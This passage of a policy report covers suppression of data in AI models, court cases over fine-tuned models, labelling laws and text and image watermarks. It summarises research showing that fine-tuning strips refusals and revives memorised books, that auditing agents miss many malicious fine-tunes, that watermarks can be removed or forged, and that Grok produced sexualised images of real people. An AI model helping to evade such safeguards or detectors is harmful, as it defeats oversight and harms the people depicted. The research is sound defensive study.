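The law does not always require removal. In a 2019 case about removing links from Google's results for a person's name, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google had to use measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching those links through such a search. Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying information. This is close to the court's earlier standard for blocking kino.to, and suppression in an AI model could meet it without being perfect. The comparison is limited because Google was linking to pages that other people had published, whereas an AI company builds its own model and chooses the training data.

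Bogen and colleagues accept part of this reply. They expect regulators to sometimes settle for a company's reasonable best efforts, and not to demand huge fines if a model still occasionally produces something close to the removed data. Shankar and colleagues think that in copyright cases, under ordinary conditions, suppression is sufficient against people who try to make a model repeat a text word for word. That view is reasonable if the law covers only output, but the Munich court did not read German copyright law that way.

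Suppressing personal data may help a company justify its use under data protection law. A company that relies on its legitimate interests to use personal data must weigh them against the interests of the people concerned. The EDPB says that output filters and attempts to "remove or suppress personal data" after training may help the company in that balance. It also suggests letting people report that a model has repeated their data, so that the company can reproduce the problem and try unlearning. But a measure can help in the balance without making the model anonymous, and the company must still comply with the rest of the GDPR.

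Whether suppression is enough for anonymity depends a good deal on who can access the weights. A user of a chatbot on a company's servers usually cannot compress the model, or fine-tune it as freely as Deeb and Roger did. Once a company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can do both, so a regulator could easily regard compression and fine-tuning as means that people are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB accepts that a regulator may reach different conclusions about a public model and an internal one. It also tells regulators to consider unintended disclosure, so a company cannot assume that its weights will stay secret.

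If a person asks a company to suppress their phone number, the company must keep the number in some form, because a filter has to recognise it to block it in every answer. Facebook ran into this problem when it tried to stop people from spreading intimate pictures without consent. It asked the people in those pictures to upload them to a Facebook tool so that it could recognise and remove other copies.

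## Do safeguards survive fine-tuning and downloadable models?

A company that suppresses unwanted output usually leaves the material in the weights, so it has to keep control of the model to keep that material suppressed. Anyone who downloads a model can run it without the company's filters. Customers who fine-tune a model change its weights, which often weakens refusals even when every training example is harmless. After researchers fine-tuned models on Haruki Murakami's novels, the models began to reproduce long passages from other authors' books.

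### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

If a customer fine-tunes a model to answer questions in full, using examples that contain no refusals, nothing in the new training preserves the model's earlier tendency to refuse.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, 2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on five ordinary datasets, producing 138 altered models. In 84 of these, the share of harmful requests the model answered rose by at least ten percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the kind of data. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 0.7 per cent of harmful requests. After 1,600 examples of general or programming instructions, it complied with 34 to 59 per cent. After the same number of school maths problems or medical exam questions, it complied with at most 1.4 per cent.

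The researchers also found that the altered models could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, although they refused the harmful ones less often. They trained a simple classifier on the original models' internal numbers at the end of each request, then applied it unchanged to the altered models. It still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, even in a model that complied with 92 per cent of the harmful ones. The altered models differed from the originals a few tokens later, just before the start of the answer, where the numbers for harmful requests had moved towards those for harmless requests.

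These models had at most 32 billion weights, so larger commercial systems may behave differently. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) gives a similar explanation, and cites earlier experiments in which training on as few as 100 harmless examples made refusals drop sharply. A customer can therefore remove a safeguard by accident, using training data that a reviewer would not object to.

### Books that came back

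Fine-tuning can also make a model reproduce memorised text that it normally didn't. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, using 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. They fine-tuned the models to expand plot summaries into passages in an author's style, as a commercial writing assistant might. Then they gave the models summaries of books not in the fine-tuning data and compared the output with the real text.

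For 30 of the books, the models had trained on other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they had trained only on Murakami. The table shows the average share of a book that the models' answers covered, and two comparisons that measure coincidence.

| What the researchers compared | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated books | 0.9% |
| A book and fine-tuned models' answers about an unrelated book | 11.1% |
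| A book and GPT-4o's answers before fine-tuning | 7.4% |
| A book and answers after fine-tuning on the same author | 35.2% |
| A book and answers after fine-tuning on Murakami only | 48.5% |

For some books, coverage reached 85 to 90 per cent after fine-tuning, and the longest unbroken copy was more than 460 words long. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never copied more than 26 words in a row.

A word counts as covered if it belongs to a run of at least five words that matches the book. The researchers collected 100 answers for each passage and pooled the matches, leaving out phrases that the summary already contained. Many five-word matches are ordinary English, such as "at the end of the". Coverage of 49 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a user can read half the book. In the Murakami tests, 77 per cent of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in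 runs of 50 or more. Those longer runs made up roughly 3 per cent of an average book.

For some books, the share reproduced was much higher than the average. GPT-4o reproduced 69 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and 44 per cent of *The Hunger Games* in runs of more than 50 words. Coverage was generally higher for popular books, and the Murakami tests included bestsellers such as *Twilight*. This may explain why training on Murakami appeared to work better than training on the same author as the test book, so comparing the two averages is not fair.

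Rejecting training files that contain copyrighted books may not prevent this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, and recovered about as much of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale* as they had with Murakami. Computer-written stories had little effect. The researchers argue that Woolf's novels were already in the models' original training data, so training on them again revived other memorised books too. That is plausible, but they tested only one book this way, and the computer-written stories may differ from novels in other respects.

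An experiment with Llama 3.1 405B gives the clearest evidence that the text had been in the weights all along. Meta released versions of the model from before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. Coverage reached 92 per cent before that training and was between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent afterwards. Fine-tuning the chatbot on Murakami raised it back to between 50 and 80 per cent. The chatbot training had mostly hidden the text, as unlearning had hidden the facts that later returned.

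Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, and her co-authors on the study argue that the results could weaken AI companies' fair-use defence in the United States, where judges have given weight to the lack of evidence that models reproduce the books they trained on. A company could reply that fine-tuning a model and collecting 100 answers per passage is far from ordinary use. But a novelist using such a tool could also publish somebody else's sentences without having asked for them. When the fine-tuned GPT-4o copied more than 20 words in a row, 40 per cent of those copies came from a part of the book other than the one in the summary.

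OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have since released newer models, and these figures don't show how well those would hold up.

### The Hangzhou Ultraman case

Chinese courts have already decided what a company is responsible for when its customers do the fine-tuning. SCLA, the licensee that sued over Ultraman in Guangzhou, brought another case in Hangzhou in February 2024. The defendant ran a platform that Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *News Release* (2025) calls Tentacle AI. Its users uploaded pictures of Ultraman and used them to train LoRA models, which are small sets of extra weights. Other users could add one of these to the platform's image generator and generate Ultraman every time. According to Hogan Lovells, the platform displayed Ultraman pictures and models on its homepage under "Recommendations" and "IP Works".

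On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping its users infringe. In the translation in China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, a host is liable only if it is at fault for the specific infringement. The court did not require hosts to check all uploads in advance. It found the platform at fault because Ultraman is famous and the infringing pictures were in plain view. The platform also earned membership fees, rewarded users for publishing models and told them it would not review their uploads. The platform started blocking the material after SCLA sued, which convinced the court that it could have done so earlier.

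The court also considered how LoRA models work. An ordinary image generator's output varies too much for a host to easily foresee what a user will get. But a LoRA model trained on Ultraman reliably produces him, and on this platform its cover picture often showed him. A host can therefore spot the problem before anyone makes another picture, and remove one file instead of trying to anticipate every request. This makes the duty much more practical than the keyword filtering that failed in Guangzhou.

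According to CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*, SCLA asked for RMB 300,000, the deletion of all Ultraman-related models, images and data, and a platform-wide block on the character's name and associated keywords. The court awarded RMB 30,000 (about $4,200) and ordered the platform to delete the infringing images and LoRA models. It refused to order the removal of everything related to Ultraman, because people may lawfully use the character for study, research or personal enjoyment.

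SCLA appealed, and the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment on 30 December 2024. According to Hogan Lovells, the appeal judges expected platforms to find and remove infringing content promptly, and to have reasonable terms of use, guidance for users and effective monitoring. They rejected SCLA's separate claim of unfair competition, partly because the platform had taken protective measures after the lawsuit began. Those measures had also helped to prove that the platform was at fault under copyright law.

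Users could download the LoRA models, so the deletion order may have left copies on their computers. A copyright owner can sue those users too. In the Shanghai case that cleared a platform in November 2025, the court ordered a user who had trained a LoRA model on Medusa, a character from *Battle Through the Heavens*, to pay RMB 50,000, according to OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025). The court found infringement in both the training and the publication of the model, according to a summary of the case, *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*. But suing users individually is slow, and the owner has to identify them first.

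### Three ways to offer a model

How much of an order a court can enforce depends on who holds the weights and who runs the model.

| Setting | What an order can still enforce | Who could be ordered to act |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Filters, classifiers, account limits, changes to the model, its withdrawal | The company that offers the service |
| Hosted model with a fine-tuning service | All of these, plus checks on training files and tests of each altered model | The host, and customers for what they upload |
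| Open-weight model | Choices made before release, removal from download sites, filters on services that run the model | The developer before release, then download sites, service operators and users |

A company that hosts its own model can try to carry out almost any kind of order, though it won't always succeed. A company that rents a model from someone else, as Tab did in the Guangzhou case, can still filter users' requests and the model's answers.

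A host that also sells fine-tuning can't assume that its refusal training will survive, but it still controls everything outside the weights. Liu and colleagues found that Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text still worked on a fine-tuned version of Gemini and lowered some of the model's scores, although plenty of text got through. A court that orders a filter should therefore specify that it also applies to customers' altered versions.

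Hosts can also check for dangerous fine-tuning before they let a customer use the resulting model. They usually scan the training file for prohibited content and ask the altered model test questions. Both checks can miss a customer who hides the purpose of the training. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an AI agent that could read the training file and question the model before and after fine-tuning. The test used eight malicious and five harmless fine-tuned models, all made through OpenAI's service. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, the agent detected 56.2 per cent of the malicious models. A standard set of harmful questions, used alone, detected 19.4 per cent.

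The result is encouraging, but it depends on allowing one false alarm. The researchers ran 100 audits of harmless models, so a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means a single false alarm. When they allowed none, detection fell to 6.2 per cent. Some false alarms had a real cause, since harmless training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. The agent was looking for dangerous answers, so it would probably approve a model that a customer had fine-tuned on Virginia Woolf's writing. The host would need a separate test for copying to catch recovered books.

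### Can developers make the weights resist?

Once a model can be downloaded, the developer can no longer check the files people use to train it. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) point out in *TamperBench* that this rules out every defence that works during or after fine-tuning. Researchers call a safeguard in the weights tamper-resistant if it survives attempts to train it away.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored the harmfulness of answers from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack. One defence, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the defended model scored 0.18 on the general knowledge test, compared with about 0.45 without the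 defence, so few people would choose to use it. Some other defences worked fairly well when the researchers deliberately weakened the attack, so they might still help against accidental damage.

Developers must also finish their defence before release, while an attacker can keep training afterwards. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defences to four models and trained each defended model for longer than such tests usually do. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it had been at release. The defences mostly delayed this increase, although one defence kept harmful answers rare on one model throughout, and some attacks also damaged the model's general abilities.

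A newer method trains the model against much longer simulated attacks. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* tested it on a small model with 1.5 billion weights. In the best case, the method cut the share of harmful answers after an attack from 56 per cent with ordinary safety training to 18 per cent. In the worst case, it cut the share only from 76 to 71 per cent.

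The method also helped on somewhat larger models, according to the same 2026 paper. But a court could hardly rely on a safeguard whose failure rate depends so much on which training data the attacker chooses.

Leaving material out of the original training has worked better. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models also withstood harmless fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, which quickly undid a safeguard the researchers had added after training. However, their longest attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, so the experiment doesn't show what a well-funded group could achieve. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that the model runs only with authorisation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes this as promising but not yet demonstrated on the most capable models. Encryption would also remove much of the appeal of open-weight models,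 since users would need permission to run them.

### What a court can order after release

Once people can download a model, a court can't usefully order its developer to add a filter or remove a song from the model. The developer could release a corrected version, but people could keep using the old one, and anyone who runs the model can leave out a watermarking step. The best time to act is before release, when a regulator could require the developer to filter the training data, or to test whether fine-tuning the model undoes its safeguards.

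After a model is released, courts and regulators have to look for other companies within their reach. A site that distributes altered models is in much the same position as the Hangzhou platform, and a court can order it to remove a model that reliably produces a protected character. A business that offers an open-weight model to the public can filter requests and answers like any other host. Such orders would affect many casual users, who don't have the hardware or patience to run a large model themselves, but would do little to stop someone who already has a copy and a suitable computer.

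Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. The developer may also be abroad, which matters more as Chinese open-weight models become more popular. Liu and colleagues suggest that copyright law could help. If the weights contain copies of a book, a British court could hear a claim over a model available in Britain, even if the developer trained it elsewhere. Getty's claim against Stability AI failed because the High Court found no copies of its works in the weights.

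A U.S. order against publishing model weights could face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do.

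## Do labels and watermarks stay on AI-generated content, and do people notice them?

Many labels and watermarks are lost before AI-generated content reaches people who don't know where it came from. A screenshot removes metadata, paraphrasing weakens a text watermark, and social media platforms often fail to show the marks that survive. People who do see a label tend to trust the content less, even when it is true.

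### How the marks work and how they get lost

A visible label is a word, icon or logo on a picture, or a spoken notice in a recording. People can understand it without software, but many labels are in a corner of the picture, where anyone can crop them out.

Provenance metadata is stored in the image file, separately from the picture itself. The main standard, C2PA, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. An image generator that follows the standard writes a short record of how it made the picture and calculates a number, called a hash, from the picture's data. It then signs both with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature to see which company signed the record and whether the picture has changed since.

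Such a record is hard to forge without the key, but it is easily lost. A screenshot copies what is on the screen into a new file without the record. Social media platforms also often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, according to Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*.

A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it is a set of tiny changes spread over many pixels, or a pattern in the random noise the generator starts from. In text, it is a pattern in the choice of words.

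| | Screenshot | Re-saving or compression | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | Stays | Stays | Lost if somebody crops it or paints over it |
| Provenance metadata | Lost | Often lost | Often lost, or the signature no longer matches |
| Image watermark | Usually stays | Usually stays | Weaker after heavy editing |
| Text watermark | Stays if somebody copies out the exact words | Stays | Weaker after paraphrase, usually lost in translation |

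### What four laws require

The EU, China, California and India all now require companies to mark AI-generated content, but they don't require the same marks.

| | In force since | Hidden mark | Visible label | Duty of platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Text, images, audio and video | Deepfakes, and some published texts | None, only encouragement to keep marks |
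| China | 1 September 2025 | Metadata in files; watermarks optional | Content that could confuse or mislead the public | Check for marks and label what they find |
| California | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio and video | Only if the user wants one | From January 2027, show provenance data and not knowingly strip it |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Metadata or similar in realistic images, audio and video | The same content | Large platforms must ask users, check their answers and label |

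EU law requires providers, which offer an AI system under their own name, to put a machine-readable mark in its output and give people a way to detect it. Deployers, which use such a system professionally, must put a visible label on deepfakes, meaning realistic images, recordings or videos that resemble existing people, places or events and that viewers could mistake for authentic. Deployers must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that people who use AI purely privately are not deployers, so a hobbyist who makes a deepfake has no duty to label it.

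Visible labels have been compulsory in the EU since 2 August 2026, as have hidden marks for new systems. The EU postponed the hidden-mark requirement only for systems already on the market, which had until 2 December to comply. That extension has just ended, as iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported on the day. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

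The AI Act requires hidden marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art. The Commission interprets "robust" to mean that a detector can still recognise the mark after common alterations and deliberate attacks. No existing technique meets all four requirements, so the code of practice calls for providers to use two marks on most content, signed metadata and a watermark, in the hope that one will survive if the other doesn't. A watermark alone is enough for plain text in a chat window, which can't carry metadata, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

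To check whether a picture with no visible mark is AI-generated, fact-checkers currently have to upload it to each provider's detector in turn, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Signatories of the code must fix this by 2 February 2027, either by routing all queries through a shared standard or by adding a public signpost to the content that names the right detector.

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the providers' part of the code, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission's list does not include the image generator Midjourney or xAI, whose chatbot Grok was involved in the Amsterdam court case. Companies may comply in other ways, but regulators will then expect them to explain how their measures compare with those in the code.

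China's labelling measures are stricter in several respects. The accompanying standard, GB 45438-2025, requires the text of a label on a picture to be at least 5 per cent as high as the picture's shortest side. An audio label can be a spoken notice or the letters "AI" in Morse code. The metadata must include the provider's name and a reference number for the content. Platforms must check for this metadata. They must label a post as AI-generated if they find it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user says so, and as suspected AI-generated if they only detect signs of it. The measures also forbid people to remove, forge or hide marks, or to supply tools for doing so.

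A Chinese user can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label. The user then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months. This option is reasonable for a film studio, but dishonest users can also request unlabelled copies.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generators with more than a million monthly users, but doesn't cover text. The hidden mark must identify the company, the system and the time of creation, and must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as technically feasible. A 2025 amendment delayed the start from January to August 2026 and added duties for large platforms from 2027 and for camera makers from 2028. A company that licenses its model to others must withdraw the licence within 96 hours of discovering that a licensee has disabled the marks. This makes sense for a business customer,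 but does little about somebody who has downloaded an open-weight model and left out the watermarking step.

India's rules cover only realistic images, audio and video. A draft from October 2025 would have required a label covering at least 10 per cent of a picture. The final version requires only that the label be prominent, which pleased the technology companies but could allow small labels. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask people whether a post is AI-generated and use technical means to check the answer.

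### A text watermark in numbers

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a simple text watermark in 2023. Before the model picks each word, a program uses a secret key and the preceding word to split the vocabulary in half. It calls one half green and makes those words slightly more probable. A word that is green after "the" may not be green after "a", so the text doesn't keep repeating the same few words.

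A person who doesn't know the key will pick green words about half the time. In a text of 200 words, that means about 100 green words. Suppose the detector finds 140. To judge whether this could be luck, it calculates how far the count is from 100, measured in standard deviations. For *n* words, *g* of which are green:

z = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

Here, z = 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. A detector that flags texts only when z is above 4 will wrongly flag about one human text in 30,000. A university that checked 300,000 essays would wrongly accuse about ten students.

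Now suppose somebody rewrites the text, replacing 60 per cent of the words. The 80 words that remain are still 70 per cent green, which gives 56 green words. Half of the 120 new words are expected to be green by chance, which adds 60. The expected total is 116, and z falls to 2.3.

| Share of words replaced | Expected green words, out of 200 | z |
|---|---|---|
| None | 140 | 5.7 |
| 20% | 132 | 4.5 |
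| 40% | 124 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 116 | 2.3 |
| All | 100 | 0 |

The real loss can be greater. Whether a word is green depends on the word before it, so replacing one word can also spoil the signal from the next. If the replaced 60 per cent were scattered at random, only about 16 per cent of words would be originals that still follow the original word before them, and z would fall to about 0.9.

Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more rewritten texts. In the example where z averages 2.3, a threshold of 2 would catch more than half of the rewrites, but it would also wrongly flag about 23 in every 1,000 human texts. That error rate is too high for any teacher or court to accept a flag as proof.

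A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. With 70 per cent green words, z reaches 4 at 100 words. After the 60 per cent rewrite in the table, reaching 4 would take 625 words. At 50 words, even the unedited text scores 2.8. A watermark can therefore identify a long report fairly well but not a short social media post, and false claims often spread through short posts.

### From SynthID to Claude

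Google DeepMind published a more refined method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature* in October 2024, after testing it on nearly 20 million answers from its chatbot Gemini. Users rated the watermarked answers about as highly as the others. Claude now uses a version of it. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the watermark does not favour particular words. When several words would fit equally well, a language model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With the watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine that number. The choices still look random to readers, but a detector with the key can check whether they match the key.

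The example with green words therefore only approximates how Claude's watermark works, but rewriting weakens both for the same reason. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the watermark completely, but replacing every word will. The watermark is also weaker in facts and computer code, where fewer words would fit. After "2 + 2 =", for example, only "4" is correct, so the watermark can't change what comes next.

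Some writers feared that this would make the text worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a Sheffield professor who helped lead the drafting of the EU code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the drafters set the length threshold at 200 tokens, about 150 words, after discussing it with major providers. In the green-word example, 150 words would give a z of 4.9, so the watermark could still be detectable in a text of that length.

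By December 2026, Anthropic had added text watermarks to all its listed models, including older ones. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably under some settings. Anyone can check a file's metadata with a free tool, but the text detector is open only to some businesses and to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, so an ordinary reader can't check an article Claude wrote for the watermark. The EU code allows companies to limit access in this way because text detection is less reliable.

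The mark can also mislead people who find it. Claude watermarks its translations because it chooses every word, although the Commission counts AI translation as light editing that needs no mark. If a Polish journalist writes an article and has Claude translate it into English, the detector may find a strong watermark even though every idea came from the journalist.

In August 2026, a developer named Guillaume Meyer released a tool that he says can remove Claude's watermark. In *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think* (2026), the law professor Lilian Edwards says she thinks Anthropic still complies with the AI Act, because the Act asks only for what is technically feasible. The Act's code of practice expects companies to plan for realistic attacks and keep their plans up to date, but it doesn't require a watermark that nobody can remove. Edwards also concludes that Meyer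 did not break the Act, since its marking duties apply only to providers. Supplying such a tool would be unlawful in China.

### Can any watermark resist a determined attacker?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) argues that no watermark can withstand every attempt to remove it if two assumptions hold. The first is that an attacker can judge whether a changed text or picture is still a good response to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make small changes that often preserve quality, and that a series of these changes can lead from one good response to almost any other.

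If both assumptions hold, an attacker who keeps changing a response and rejects the bad changes will eventually have a nearly random pick from all the good responses. A useful detector has to leave most good responses unflagged, because otherwise it would also flag a great deal of human work, so it probably won't flag this one. The argument applies however the watermark works, and the attacker doesn't need the key. The argument also gets stronger as AI improves, because better models are better judges of quality.

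The assumptions are plausible for an essay on a common topic. They help less if the attacker wants to keep one particular result, because the proof guarantees another good picture of, say, a politician at a rally, but not the same face, crowd and lighting. The attack may also take more effort than it is worth. The researchers distinguish this strong kind of watermark from a weaker kind, which only has to survive limited, specified changes and which their proof does not rule out.

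Real image watermarks have mostly done badly in tests of whether they can be removed. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo attacked seven research watermarking methods for their 2025 paper *UnMarker*. Afterwards, the detector for the most resistant method recognised at most 43 per cent of the marked images. They also reported removing Google's SynthID watermark from about 79 per cent of images, a figure Google disputed. In a public contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, the winning team removed 95.7 per cent of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images, Fahad Shamshad and colleagues reported in 2025.

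These results show what skilled researchers can do, but they don't measure how many ordinary users would try. The contest also used research watermarks, so its figure may not apply to a company that keeps its detector secret and limits how often people can query it.

Forging a watermark can be as harmful as removing one. If somebody copies an AI watermark onto a real photograph of a crime, the criminal can use the detector's result to claim the photograph is fake. Andreas Müller and colleagues showed in 2025 that they could forge two well-known research watermarks this way, and they needed only one marked picture to make the detector classify real photographs as AI-generated. Making a watermark harder to remove doesn't necessarily make it harder to copy, so a company has to test for both.

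Signed metadata is harder to forge, but the signature is only as reliable as the device that makes it. In September 2025, a photographer got a Nikon Z6III camera to sign a picture it had not taken, marking it as a genuine photograph. Nikon suspended its signing service and cancelled the certificates it had issued.

A missing mark says very little about whether content is AI-generated, and even a mark that is present is weaker evidence than it seems. Edwards expects lawyers to use removal tools to cast doubt on watermarks as evidence, and to interpret a missing watermark in whichever way helps their client.

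### Who adds the marks, and who shows them?

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested 50 popular image generators before the EU duty to mark AI-generated content began. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and for an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump at McDonald's. They found machine-readable marks from 19 of the 50 generators (38 per cent), and five of those 19 marked only some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata and eight used watermarks, with one using both.

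Large companies that ran their own models did best, with marks on eight of ten systems. But the marks often disappeared when another business built an app on the same model. Six of the eight watermarks came from software included with open-weight models, and the app makers did not mention them. Many other apps built on the same model families had no detectable watermark.

Only nine of the 50 generators put a visible label on their pictures, and five of those let users remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription, which left four (8 per cent) with a label that users couldn't simply switch off. The study measured what companies did before labelling was mandatory, so the figures for 2026 are probably higher. But companies that sell unlabelled pictures as a premium feature clearly believe some customers will pay for them.

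Journalists have posted marked files to test whether platforms label them. In October 2025, the *Washington Post* made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, left its C2PA metadata in place and uploaded it to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, and it put the notice in the description, where most people would not look. The same month, Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that platforms had correctly labelled about 30 per cent of 516 test posts containing AI-generated images or videos.

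Technical difficulty does not fully explain the failures, because several of these platforms belong to companies that had publicly promised to label AI content, and platforms can read C2PA metadata with free software. Recognising other companies' watermarks is harder, so the shared detection system planned for February 2027 matters. Both tests are more than a year old, but EU law has not changed the platforms' position much, since the Commission's guidelines only encourage them to preserve marks and make them identifiable. California's duty for platforms, which begins on 1 January 2027, will be a better test.

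### What readers do with a label

Many readers take an "AI-generated" label as a warning that the content is false, although the label only describes how the content was made. In a study published in 2024, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines with an AI label as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. Labelling a headline "false" had about three times the effect. Many participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely on its own.

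Labels may be even less effective at reducing persuasion. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) asked 1,601 Americans to read AI-written arguments about public policy. The arguments moved people's views by nearly ten percentage points on average, and labelling them as AI-written made no significant difference. People did notice the labels, since about 95 per cent of those who saw one believed it. The result makes sense because the quality of a policy argument doesn't depend on who wrote it.

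A video presented as showing a real event is different because its value as evidence depends on where it came from. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) showed people fake videos of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing, and clearly warned some of them that the video was a deepfake. The warning helped, but many people who believed it still relied on the video when judging whether the person was guilty.

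Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe, using true and false claims with AI-generated or human-made pictures. The labels made both true and false claims with AI pictures less credible. When some pictures had AI labels, people were also more inclined to believe false claims that came with unlabelled human-made pictures. Apparently, they took the missing label as a sign that the whole post was reliable.

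The error gets worse when platforms miss many AI pictures. Suppose 40 of the 100 pictures in someone's feed are AI-generated and the platform labels 30 per cent of them, as in the Indicator test. It labels 12 and leaves 88 unlabelled, 28 of them AI-generated. A reader who assumes that every unlabelled picture is a real photograph will be wrong about nearly a third of them. The labels have reduced the share of AI pictures among the unlabelled ones only from 40 to 32 per cent, but they may have made the reader much more confident that those pictures are real.

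All these experiments put the label where participants could hardly miss it. Someone scrolling through a feed on a phone may never see it, especially if it is in a description they have to open. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a label than of how many notice it. Under the EU code, an icon should go in a top corner of a picture or near a headline, and long videos should repeat it for people who join late.

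### Why marks are still useful

Edwards doubts that labelling laws will stop dishonest people, who she expects will avoid the automatic marks that ordinary people accept. She compares these laws with the failed attempts to make senders label spam. This is a strong argument against relying on watermarks to prevent fraud. But most people who use AI are not trying to deceive anyone, and a mark can help them and their readers.

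A picture can mislead people even when its maker was honest. Suppose someone makes a joke picture of a flooded city, friends share it without saying it is a joke, and by evening a local newspaper is asking the fire service about the flood. The newspaper can avoid that mistake if the picture still has metadata or a watermark that the editor can check. Nobody tried to remove the mark, so it only has to survive ordinary handling. A watermark has a good chance of surviving, but metadata often won't until platforms stop deleting it.

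Labels and watermarks also help organisations that want to be open about their use of AI. A news agency can require its photographers to supply signed files, and an advertising firm can show a client which pictures came from a generator. AI developers can use the marks to keep generated material out of their training data, because too much of it can make new models worse. These uses require companies to add marks by default and make detectors easy to use, but the marks don't need to resist an expert attack.

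Honest users will stop using marks, however, if the marks do them too much harm. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, whose comments Uuk summarises, points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know it is AI-generated. A novelist who used Claude to correct a few chapters may reasonably worry about how readers will react to a watermark, even though light corrections will often leave too little of it to detect. A more precise visible label would help, because "edited with AI" and "generated by AI" describe very different things. The EU's icon has separate versions for generated and modified content, but the code doesn't require anyone to use them, and a plain "AI" label is enough.

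## Should an order name a method or a result?

EU law requires companies to mark AI-generated content but lets them choose the technique. Whether an order names a method or a result largely determines who bears the risk if the safeguard fails. If a court orders a company to install a keyword filter, the company has complied once the filter is running, even if users get around it the next day. But if the court orders the company to stop producing a certain kind of picture, it has not complied until the pictures stop.

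An order that names a method is easier to obey and to check, because the company knows what to build and an official can see whether it exists. But the judge has to choose the technique, usually knows less about the system than the company does, and may choose one that is useless on the next model. An order that names a result lets the company change its safeguards without going back to court, but no company can guarantee that a model will never produce a particular output.

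### The ban on Grok's undressing images

Around 29 December 2025, Elon Musk announced that users of the social network X could edit pictures there with Grok. Many used it to undress people. Researchers estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. They judged 65 per cent of a sample of 20,000 images to be sexualised and applied that share to about 4.6 million images, according to PPC Land (2026).

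xAI responded on 4 January by strengthening its filters against requests for sexualised images of children. On 9 January it limited image generation to paying users, and on 14 January X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. On 16 January the *Guardian* reported that Grok could still make videos of real women stripping to bikinis. xAI tightened its safeguards again on 20 January.

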